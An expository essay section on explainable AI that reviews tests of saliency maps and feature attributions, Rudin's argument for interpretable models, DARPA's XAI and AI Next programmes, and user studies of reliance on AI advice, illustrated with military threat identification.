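People tend to judge a saliency map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves, but that match is not evidence about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test that does not rely on human judgment. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned about birds, so a map that explains how it recognised a bird should change drastically.

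The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same map as before. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative contributions no longer bore any relation to the original ones, but the outline of the bird remained visible, and someone looking at the map could have mistaken it for a real explanation.

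In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. Adebayo and colleagues noted that such maps look like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a trained model. A crisp outline of a tank on an operator's screen may therefore show only that the picture contains a tank-shaped outline.

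*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) made the verdict on Guided Backpropagation less certain by finding that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. Its experiments used pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these pictures, because their maps from a trained network looked clearly different from those from a network with random weights. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the map could still misrepresent how the network used them.

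### Deleting the inputs

The deletion test checks an attribution against the model's behaviour. The tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, runs the model again, and measures how far the score falls:

drop = score(whole input) − score(input without its top-ranked features)

A large drop in the score supports the explanation, because the model evidently relied on those inputs. In the transponder example, removing the transponder lowers the score by 0.60 and removing the heading lowers it by 0.50, so SHAP ranked the two correctly.

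The attributions of 0.40 and 0.30 are each 0.20 smaller than the actual drops. A measure called infidelity detects this mismatch by averaging the squared difference between the change an explanation predicts and the change that occurs. For the model without a combination effect, the errors would be zero, so an engineer who compared predicted and actual drops could tell the two models apart even though their attributions are identical. Checking that the attributions add up would not help, because complete methods pass that check trivially, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes.

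Another test, sufficiency, keeps only the top-ranked inputs and checks whether the score holds up. It can contradict the deletion test. Imagine that two receivers pick up the same missile-radar signal from a contact that is also heading inbound, and that the model gives these scores:

| Available inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 |
| One receiver and the heading | 0.90 |
| Both receivers, no heading | 0.80 |
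| One receiver only | 0.80 |
| Heading only | 0.20 |

One explanation gives the first receiver as the main reason, and another gives the heading. Deleting the first receiver doesn't change the score, because the second still carries the signal, while deleting the heading lowers the score by 0.10, so the deletion test favours the heading. The sufficiency test favours the receiver, which alone keeps the score at 0.80, compared with 0.20 for the heading alone. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that deletion, sufficiency and infidelity can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the others. They conclude that whoever picks the test has to justify it by the purpose of the explanation. An operator deciding whether one broken receiver could have caused the flag needs the deletion result,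 while sufficiency would suit someone who wants to know whether the signal alone was enough.

Testers also have to choose what to put in place of a deleted pixel. A picture with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange, not because the hidden part was important. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the top-ranked inputs with values drawn from their training data and averaged the drop in score over the top one to five inputs. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues retrained the network on pictures with the top-ranked pixels already removed, so that blanked areas were no longer unusual. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods then did no better than a random choice of pixels. However, retraining produces a different network from the one the explanations described.

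Methods rank differently depending on the test. On one image task, *DeepFaith* (2025) compared methods on ten faithfulness scores. KernelSHAP had an average rank of 4.2, far better than LIME at 12.3 and plain saliency maps at 13.2. The new method proposed in the paper had the best average rank, 3.4.

### Several explanations for one output

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-one had run into conflicting explanations of the same output. One described a refused loan for which one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason against refusal.

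The researchers then measured how common this was, using LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. They trained one network, which had seven inputs, on the records of American defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial risk score, had rated for likelihood of reoffending. Ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top eleven words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods were compared on large segments or on pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90 on segments, but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

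Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods compute different quantities. A gradient gives the effect of one extra knot of speed, while SHAP gives how much speed contributes to the difference between the score and the average score. Both can be correct and still produce different rankings. A developer with time can work out why the rankings differ, but an operator who sees only the list from the method the display's designer chose will not know that another method would have produced a different one.

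Attributions can also vary when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions and got different attributions. This need not be an error. If fast aircraft in the training data also fly high, one model may rely on speed and another on altitude, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are correlated like this, no method can rank every input in a way that is both faithful to each model and the same for all equally good models. A software update could therefore change the reasons shown to an operator without changing any of the labels.

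### What attributions provably cannot tell

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that the share of a model's output that SHAP or Integrated Gradients assigns to a feature does not, in general, show whether the output would fall if that feature were reduced. For example, SHAP could give speed a large positive share of a threat score, yet the score might not fall if the aircraft slowed down.

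A model whose only input is speed shows why. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between a track's score and the average score over a baseline collection, so speed gets the entire difference. If a track at 400 knots scores 0.60 and the average is 0.40, the attribution for speed is +0.20, whether a slightly slower track would score 0.55 or 0.65. The attribution compares the track's score with the baseline average and doesn't show how a small change in speed would affect the score.

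The general proof uses the same gap. A flexible network can behave in any way near a given track, and its scores far from that track can be adjusted until the attribution takes any chosen value. So for any attribution, one model that produces it has a score that rises with speed near the track, and another has a score that falls. In the worst case, any rule for guessing the direction from the attribution alone has a rate of correct detections no higher than its rate of false alarms, which is no better than flipping a coin.

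The theorem covers every model that a flexible network could represent, but ordinary training might still produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks for each. They tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the score, and if the score was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed near chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which depend only on the model's behaviour near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was near chance.

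Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. For ten inputs, and for models whose scores do not change too abruptly, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of real sensitivities with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method is impractical for whole images. An operator with one specific question needs far fewer runs. Nguyen and colleagues' system includes a what-if tool in which a person edits a value and sees the new score. Because the tool reruns the model, it shows the actual effect of that edit on the score.

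### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had already gone further in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. If explanations are right nine times in ten, the user cannot tell which ones are wrong. Rudin also showed that saliency maps for two different labels can look nearly the same. In a picture of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" both highlighted the dog's face, so they gave no evidence that the first label was the correct one.

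Rudin argued that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, although accuracy is the usual defence of opaque models. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial score that could draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. A few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well. She explained that many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. She concluded that developers should look for a simple model first, and suggested that governments could forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable one exists.

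The main reply is that raw images and signals don't provide readable inputs. Even a short decision tree gives nobody a reason if it tests whether pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.6. A readable rule needs concepts such as "turret" or "wheel", and deep networks owe much of their success to learning how to turn pixels into such concepts. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) describes how this changed target recognition in synthetic-aperture radar, which builds pictures from radar echoes. Engineers used to write separate stages for removing noise, finding edges and extracting features, followed by handcrafted rules, but networks that learn the features themselves were more accurate.

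Rudin accepted that images are harder and pointed to networks designed to be partly readable. Her group built one that classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with typical parts from training pictures, so the comparison that explains the output also produces it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a classifier whose output can be traced to individual patches of the image. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the weights, as they should if they reflect what the model learned. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) pursues the same aim for text, while separate research examines the internals of ordinary language models. With images, though, a patch shows only where the evidence was, and the viewer still has to guess what it was.

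Rudin's argument is therefore stronger for some kinds of threat identification than for others. Radar tracks consist of speeds, altitudes, headings and transponder replies, which operators already understand. A developer who wants to use an opaque model on them should at least try a readable one first. But nobody has shown that a fully readable model can match a deep network at finding vehicles in aerial pictures, and post-hoc methods remain the common choice there.

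### Image explanations in 2025 and 2026

Developers often use attributions to catch shortcuts, such as identifying curtains by the presence of a bed. In a well-known case from 2019, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the researchers then found the watermark was much more common in horse pictures than in the others. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether such methods can tell a shortcut from a harmless mark. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, which made it useless. In the third, the training pictures had no watermark.

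The networks in the first group did use the shortcut. When the watermark stopped being a clue, their chance of scoring a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat fell from 92% to 79%. But all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a clue or a useless mark in training explained 2% to 3%. A developer who saw the highlight and concluded that the network was using the shortcut would have been right about the first group and wrong about the others.

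Clark and colleagues attribute the highlights to brightness and sharp edges. When they stored the same pictures with light and dark values swapped, three of the methods mostly gave the watermarked area less importance, though the networks classified the pictures about equally well. The study covered versions of Integrated Gradients and SHAP but not Grad-CAM or LIME.

Nishankar and colleagues did include both in a comparison of 13 methods on eight image networks. One was a convolutional network, the older design for which researchers developed most of the methods, and the other seven were newer transformer-based designs. They first checked whether the brightest point of each map fell inside a box drawn around the object. Grad-CAM's did for 98% of the pictures on the convolutional network, but for only 55% on one of the newer networks, where a random point would have scored 61%. Overall, the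 methods' rankings on different networks had an average correlation of 0.35. A unit that replaces its image classifier therefore cannot assume that its existing explanation method will still work.

The high scores overstated how well the methods located objects, because the boxes were large and mostly central. When the researchers measured how much of each map lay within the object's exact outline, none of the gradient-based or Grad-CAM methods exceeded 60%. Such tests also reward a map for covering the object, even if the network relies on something else. If a network identifies launchers by the desert around them, a faithful map should highlight the desert, and it would score badly. The benchmark also measured faithfulness directly, but the results were inconclusive. On one measure, with its standard settings, every method scored close to zero, and the differences between methods were no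 larger than chance would produce.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, finds attribution methods useful for triage, debugging and initial audits, but insufficient when someone needs to know how the model arrived at its output. That seems about right, given the results above. Triage, debugging and initial audits all leave time to check a suspicion by other means, such as cropping out the watermark and running the model again.

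Military sensors add a further difficulty because most published tests use ordinary photographs. In a radar image, a vehicle may appear as a few bright points where metal corners reflect the signal, with no recognisable outline. According to *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images*, activation maps designed for optical images, such as Grad-CAM, often fail to capture how a target's energy is distributed in a radar image. The paper proposes a replacement, so its criticism of the older maps may be biased, but an operator would also have more trouble noticing a bad map on a radar image than on a photograph.

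## DARPA's explainable AI research and the AI Next campaign, 2015 to 2026

DARPA formulated its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in 2015, before LIME or SHAP existed. It set out to measure whether people decide better with an explanation than without one. Most tests of saliency maps and attributions only compare the explanation with the model.

The XAI research teams started work in May 2017 and finished in 2021. In 2017, Dawn Meyerriecks of the CIA also said she would not consider AI output fit for decisions unless the system showed how it had reached it. In September 2018, DARPA announced AI Next, a much larger campaign with explainability as one of several aims.

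### What DARPA asked for

In August 2016 the programme's manager, David Gunning, presented the plan to universities and companies that might bid for the work. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, defined the user as someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. He said the system should explain individual decisions to that person, which is all that Meyerriecks's homework covers. It should also convey its general strengths and weaknesses, how it would behave in future and, "perhaps", how to correct its mistakes.

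DARPA chose two problem areas, data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, an analyst searches a large collection of video, pictures and text, and the system recommends items, such as a clip of two trucks being loaded, and explains why it picked them. Gunning wanted reasons that were not obvious from the video alone. In autonomy, an operator sends a simulated drone on missions. The system explains its behaviour in a review afterwards, and the operator decides which tasks to give it next time.

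According to the programme's web page, *Explainable artificial intelligence*, DARPA chose the two areas because they combine important military problems with two important kinds of machine learning: classification, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. Intelligence analysts were an obvious group to help because, as TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) reports, they have to pore over huge volumes of data from videos and cameras. But neither task, as Gunning described it, put the user under a time limit close to the one minute that the Patriot crew had in 2003.

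### Three ways to get an explanation

Gunning's slides include a chart that plots accuracy against explainability for the main types of model, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. The chart has no numbers on its axes, and Gunning marked it "notional". It reflects an assumption that developers must give up some accuracy to get a model people can follow, which Rudin disputed in 2019. DARPA wanted the programme to reduce this trade-off and funded three strategies for doing so.

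The strategy closest to Rudin's was to learn interpretable models. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas used a family of models that includes decision trees to recognise what people were doing in cooking videos. The team's display let users correct the model and add background knowledge.

In another strategy, which DARPA called deep explanation, developers modify a neural network so that it learns features people can name, or add a component that generates explanations. Raytheon BBN, a research company, matched units inside a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so the system could give a reason such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". Gunning and Aha also mention training a second network to write explanations without working out what the first network's features mean. This is riskier because the second network could learn to write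 plausible sentences that have little to do with the first network's calculation.

Model induction, the approach LIME uses, tests a model from outside without changing it. Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts that a user would recognise, recorded how the model's output changed, and built a causal model from the results. It presented the results to the user as a narrative.

Gunning had expected eight to twelve teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year, and DARPA chose eleven. Three worked on both problem areas, three only on autonomy and five only on data analytics. They began with problems they chose themselves, including the computer game StarCraft II, Atari games, driving simulators, questions about photographs, and news websites. None of the first test problems that Gunning and Aha list involved a person deciding whether a real object was hostile.

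### How DARPA planned to test explanations on people

The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator, prepared a framework for experiments with four conditions. In three, people would do a task using the new system with its full explanations, with only part of each explanation, or with no explanations. The fourth would use the best available system that could not produce explanations.

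An explanation can help analysts even when the explainable system as a whole is worse than an unexplained one. Suppose analysts pick the right items 70% of the time with a new model and 75% of the time when its outputs are explained. The explanation has added five percentage points, but if the same analysts reach 78% with a more accurate model that gives no explanations, they would do better with that one. A study that compares only the first two figures would not show this.

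The evaluators also distinguished several ways to judge an explanation: whether users found it clear and useful, whether they could predict what the system would do, how well they performed the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. An explanation can score well on one measure and poorly on another. A user may be pleased with an explanation and still have a wrong idea of the system, or may understand the system well but take too long to use that understanding.

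A separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists its members as himself, Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller. Under Gunning's original plan for DARPA, the team would not only give advice but also summarize psychological theories within a year and then build a computational model that could predict how good an explanation would be. Developers could have used such a model to reject poor explanations without recruiting people to try them.

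By 2019 the published schedule listed a "theoretical model" instead. The team had by then produced criteria for judging explanations, ways to measure users' understanding, and a diagram of how an explanation might lead to better performance and appropriate trust. These help in designing an experiment, but they do not predict its result. Gunning and Aha conceded that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but wrote that only experiments with people could measure it.

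Gunning had also planned for all teams to face common test problems in the second phase, which would have made their results comparable. In 2019 he and Aha described problems that the developers and the evaluator would select together. The results DARPA later publicised came from different tasks, including chest scans, driving and aircraft photographs, so they do not show which of the three strategies worked best.

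### What 12,700 participants showed

Matt Turek, who took over as programme manager, summarised the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in July 2021. He reported that the teams' studies had 12,700 participants. Of these, 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and a researcher guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

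People preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that only gave decisions. This is probably the least useful finding for an operator, because people can prefer an explanation that makes them worse at the task. The students who looked for camouflaged soldiers at Fort Sill trusted an automated aid more after hearing why it made mistakes, even when the aid was poor.

Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They are therefore useful in a fairly narrow range of situations. The captain of the *Vincennes* faced a difficult decision that an explanation might have helped with, but he was also directing a gun battle and had perhaps a minute to spare.

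Turek also reported that explanations helped more when the system was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. If this holds for threat identification, it matters because most flags are wrong when hostile tracks are rare. But Turek's slides omit effect sizes and the tasks the lesson came from, and it is hard to know how far it extends from driving games and photographs to a radar console.

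Another lesson was that measures can change over time, so an operator's trust at the end of a one-hour study may be a poor guide to their trust after six months of false alarms.

By 2025, researchers still had not agreed on how to measure explanations. In a talk that year, recorded in Dagstuhl's *Explainability in Focus*, Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow returned to the original vision of XAI, in which an explanation should increase a non-expert's understanding and lead to appropriate trust. She said that researchers now had many technical measures of explanations, but used different terms for them and took the measurements in different ways.

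### Predicting the system, advising it and finding sabotage

In one study, Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare on software that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. The Rutgers method explains a classification by showing training examples. It treats the choice of examples as a teaching problem and selects the small set most likely to lead a learner to the model's conclusion.

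Turek reported that radiologists in a study could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. They had learned how the software behaved, which was one of DARPA's goals, but this does not show that they made better diagnoses. Someone who can predict every answer a system will give still needs another way to tell which ones are wrong.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, let users advise a self-driving car through written rules, and the car changed its behaviour in response. This "advisability" improved safety and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. A Patriot operator might have used something similar to tell the system that friendly aircraft with broken transponders were landing nearby. The extra trust is justified only if the system follows the advice reliably, which a rise in trust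 does not show.

Carnegie Mellon University used explanation to look for sabotage in classifiers. An attacker who can tamper with training data can plant a backdoor, which lets a classifier work normally until a particular mark, the trigger, appears in a picture. For instance, the attacker could make a vehicle classifier label anything with a certain sticker as civilian. Carnegie Mellon's tool generates altered pictures that reveal possible triggers. A person looks for a suspicious patch or colour in them, cuts it out, pastes it onto other pictures and checks whether the labels change.

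As of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than automated detectors alone. The researchers also found that an attack does not need the exact trigger, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit the backdoor. This is probably the clearest military use among the results Turek presented, but the user is a tester with time to experiment. An operator who received a poisoned classifier would have no reason to look for a sticker.

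### Guided Zoom

*Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) uses explanations to correct a classifier. It builds on the observation that when a network's top answer is wrong, the right answer is often ranked just below it. On a set of dog photographs, for example, the network ranked the correct breed first 86.9% of the time and in its top five 98.9% of the time.

For each of the leading labels, the software makes a saliency map and cuts out a small square around the part of the picture that most supports that label. It then blacks out that part and looks for the next best evidence, and does this once more. A second network, which has learned from similar squares in training pictures that the first network classified correctly, scores how well each square fits the label. The final score for a label is a weighted sum:

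score = 0.4 · p + 0.3 · q1 + 0.2 · q2 + 0.1 · q3

Here p is the first network's fraction for the label, and q1, q2 and q3 are the second network's fractions for the three squares, starting with the most important.

In an example with invented figures, the first network gives one aircraft variant 0.50 and a similar one 0.40. The squares that support the first variant score only 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, while those for the second score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The totals are 0.41 and 0.54, so Guided Zoom changes the answer to the second variant.

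According to Turek, this raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% on a standard collection of photographs of 100 aircraft variants. That is a little over 40 more correct answers on about 3,000 test pictures, or about one in nine errors removed. The gain was the same on dogs and larger on birds, where accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0%, although Turek described the method as particularly effective for very similar classes such as aircraft variants. When Bargal and colleagues tried it on birds with a stronger network, the gain shrank to 1.2 points.

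The result is a counterexample to the idea that explanation always reduces accuracy. However, the explanation in Guided Zoom passes from one network to another, and no person has to read it. An operator would receive a slightly more accurate label without any additional reasons for it.

Turek's slide also presented Guided Zoom as a way to confirm that the classifier looks in the correct places. Bargal and colleagues defined "the right reasons" more narrowly, as reasons consistent with those behind correct answers in training. If a network correctly labelled launchers in training by relying on the desert around them, the desert counts as a right reason under this definition, and Guided Zoom would tend to confirm the shortcut.

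### Oregon State's search for a better explanation

Oregon State University ran the most instructive series of user studies, partly because its first result was disappointing. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how the team first compared types of explanation and later changed what it asked users to do with them.

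In the first experiment, 124 people without AI training watched software play a simple war game. The software controlled a tank surrounded by four areas and chose which one to attack. Some participants got no explanation of its choices. Others got saliency maps, which highlighted the parts of the game that most influenced the software's choice, or bars showing the types of reward it predicted for each option, or both. Participants predicted the software's next move at each of 14 decisions. At the end of the two-hour session, they described in writing how they thought the software worked.

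Only the participants given both reward bars and saliency maps described the software significantly better than those given no explanation. Reward bars were more helpful than saliency maps for predicting the software's moves, but every group's success varied greatly from one decision to the next. The study found no evidence that any group improved with practice. An explanation that suited one situation did not suit the next, so a designer who must pick one console display would have no obvious choice.

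The team suspected that the software was part of the problem. It had learned which actions tended to succeed without learning how the game worked, so it may have had no coherent strategy to understand. The team built a new agent for a version of StarCraft II that predicts what will happen after each possible action and searches through the tree of predictions. The tree is a complete record of the reasons for each move, but it is so large that the team needed several attempts to make it readable.

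Twenty-two students then tried to make sense of an agent, half with the tree and half without the predictions. Those with the tree made 48 comments that used the explanation to discuss the agent's reasoning, compared with 20 from the others. Ten of the eleven students with the tree made at least one such comment, compared with five of the eleven without the predictions. The study was small and qualitative, and people who see a bigger explanation have more to comment on, so the counts do not prove that the students with the tree understood the agent better.

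The researchers noticed that these students also had to invent a method for using the explanations. The US Army had developed the after-action review in the 1970s to examine human decisions, and Oregon State adapted it for software. A facilitator first explains the setting and the agent's goal. Before each decision under review, the user states what should happen. The user then watches, describes what happened, studies the explanation to work out why, and writes down what they would change. After the last decision, the user draws general conclusions about the agent.

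*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled experiment that tested this. Participants who knew strategy games well were asked to find faults in an agent's reasoning. The researchers distinguished these faults from failures, which are visibly bad decisions. An agent can make a good move for a bad reason, just as a network can correctly report curtains because it has seen a bed. A user who looks only at the moves will miss the fault.

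Both groups had the same full explanation of the agent's reasoning. Those who followed the review procedure filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 from the others, and a larger share of their reports described real faults. They did better on each of the ten known faults and were almost six times as likely to find any particular one.

The explanations were identical, so the improvement came from the procedure. Dodge and colleagues suspect that having to predict the agent's action first made users question it when they might otherwise have accepted it. They did not test that step separately, so the experiment cannot show which part of the procedure was responsible.

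A crew with one minute to decide has no time for an after-action review, but experienced operators could hold one during training or between missions and learn where the system's reasoning tends to go wrong before they have to rely on it. Such reviews would have suited the Patriot crews of 2003, whose training had taught them to trust the system.

### Agents that nobody could explain

One XAI team reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* that many agents that seemed to perform very well were extremely brittle, meaning they broke down easily, and could not usefully be explained. Causal models gave rich explanations, but the team did not always know how to present them. Explanations had to be closely tailored to the situation, and participants formed badly wrong ideas of how the software worked.

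The brittleness is a finding about the agents as much as about explanation. An agent had scored highly in a game without learning any strategy that would work if conditions changed, and this was not apparent from its score. A commander who learned this from a failed attempt at explanation would at least know not to field the system.

DARPA had promised a library of software tools as the programme's final product. Kitware, a company on the Berkeley team, maintains one such open-source collection, XAITK, for people who build and test models. By 2019, Texas A&M University's system had run on data from Twitter, Facebook and news websites. But neither Gunning and Aha nor Turek named a military unit whose operators used XAI explanations on duty, and the teams' evidence comes from experiments.

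### AI Next and the "third wave"

DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced AI Next on 7 September 2018, at a symposium for the agency's sixtieth anniversary. DARPA (2018) described it as an investment of more than $2 billion over several years in new and existing programmes. The campaign covered much more than explainability. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* includes faster security clearances, systems that are harder to fool, and chips that use less power among its aims, and it lists explainability with common-sense reasoning under next-generation AI.

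At the rates Gunning announced in 2016, XAI's eleven teams would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years, or roughly 2% to 4% of the AI Next figure.

Counts of the campaign's programmes differ because they measure different things. A DARPA timeline refers to "some 50 new and existing programs". The 2018 announcement cites more than 20 programmes trying to advance AI and more than 60 applying it in some way. Press accounts of over 20 programmes match the count of those trying to advance AI.

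DARPA justified the campaign by dividing the history of AI into three waves. The first wave was rules that experts wrote by hand, as in tax-preparation software. Patriot's criteria for recognising a missile are rules of this kind. The second wave is systems that learn statistical patterns from large datasets, including the neural networks that now classify images and tracks. DARPA complained that these systems need a great deal of data, adapt badly to change, come with few guarantees and cannot explain their results.

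For the third wave, DARPA aimed to build systems capable of contextual reasoning, which means recognising their situation and interpreting the evidence accordingly. Patriot lacked this ability when it mistook the descending Tornado for a missile in 2003. A system that also took into account the friendly airbase ahead of the Tornado, the returning missions and the chance of a broken transponder could have judged that a landing aircraft was more likely. Walker said in 2018 that machines lacked contextual reasoning, but language models have since become much better at using context.

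StratML's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* reproduces a DARPA description of XAI as one of a handful of programmes that would make third-wave systems possible. Such systems would "build underlying explanatory models" of the world. An explanatory model in this sense helps the machine account for its data, as a model of how aircraft land accounts for a descending track. It does not by itself give the operator reasons, so a system with an excellent model of landing aircraft could still display only "friendly, 0.95".

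DARPA also acknowledged that "the failure modes of AI technologies are poorly understood". On the same page, it said that its existing applications of AI included automatic target recognition and software for assembling the chain of sensors and weapons needed to attack a target. The agency was therefore funding research into why such systems fail while helping to build them. DARPA now marks the campaign as complete.

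### What came after XAI

The later programmes mostly pursued one part of what Gunning had asked for in 2016. Competency-Aware Machine Learning, which DARPA announced in 2019, aimed at systems that assess their own performance as conditions change and report it to their human partners. An operator with such a system might learn that heavy rain has made its labels less reliable, without learning why it labelled a particular track hostile. The experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands suggests that knowing how reliable the labels are may be more useful than knowing the reason for one. However, a system's estimate of its own reliability can also be wrong in conditions it has not encountered before.

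EDGE (Enhancing Design for Graceful Extensibility) aimed to give designers tools for building interfaces that help operators understand what a complex system is doing, especially when it reaches its limits. The *Vincennes* inquiry had raised a similar problem in 1988.

Turek's slides from July 2021 contain the thinking behind another DARPA programme, In the Moment, which launched in 2022. Half of his presentation was about decisions with no right answer, where every option has bad consequences and experts disagree. Turek proposed giving the same scenarios to a group of trusted people and to a machine. Researchers would describe each one's choices as a set of measured attributes, estimate how the people's attributes are distributed, and calculate how well the machine fits that distribution. In his illustration, one decision-maker scored 0.83 for alignment and another scored 0.1. In the Moment's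 main example was battlefield medicine, where a medic may have to choose which casualty to treat first.

This basis for trust differs from an explanation. The user relies on the machine because it tends to choose as trusted people would, and may never learn its reasons. The approach fits triage better than threat identification, because whether an aircraft is an airliner is a question of fact. Several experienced people on the *Vincennes* agreed that they were facing an F-14, and a machine that matched their judgement would have been wrong too. Alignment with experts is more relevant to decisions after identification, such as how much risk to accept before firing.

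Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), also from 2022, combines neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. In principle, a network could turn pixels into named concepts, and the system could then apply readable rules to those concepts. This would partly answer the main objection to Rudin's argument, although the network's step from pixels to concepts would remain opaque.

AI Quantified, which followed in 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and cannot do. Like the work on competence, it attempts to answer Gunning's question about when a system fails. The stated aims of these research programmes are not evidence that any operator has received a working tool from them. A guarantee would depend on its assumptions about the conditions of use.

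## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions, 2019 to 2026

DARPA's user studies suggested that explanations improve decisions only on some tasks. From 2019 on, many other researchers tested this in a simpler setting, in which people made decisions with recommendations from an AI system and some of them also saw explanations. Most participants were members of the public judging reviews or pictures, so the results apply to military operators only by analogy. However, the experimenters knew the right answer to every case, so they could count how often people followed bad advice.

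### Measuring reliance

Early studies reached different conclusions about whether explanations raise trust, partly because they measured different things. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes trust, an attitude that researchers measure with questionnaires, from reliance, a behaviour they can observe. One team counted how often people followed an AI's verdicts on hotel reviews, called this trust, and found that explanations increased it. Another team asked people to rate their trust in a university-admissions algorithm and found that explanations had no effect.

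In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system was a weak guide to their behavior, accounting for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Stated reliance tended to be lower among participants who made more use of the underlying evidence and higher among those who made more use of the system's explanations.

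Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough either, because someone who agrees may have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore asked participants to answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. They left out the cases in which the first answer and the advice agreed, and calculated two scores from the rest:

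relative AI reliance = (person first wrong, AI right, person switched) / (person first wrong, AI right)

relative self-reliance = (person first right, AI wrong, person held firm) / (person first right, AI wrong)

Suppose an operator labels 20 tracks as hostile or harmless, sees the AI's label for each, and can then change their own labels. The two initially agree on ten tracks and are right about eight of those. Only the AI is right on six others, and only the operator is right on the remaining four. The table gives invented results for three displays.

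| | Bare label | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong, AI right: switched | 2 of 6 (33%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| First right, AI wrong: held firm | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Final labels correct | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

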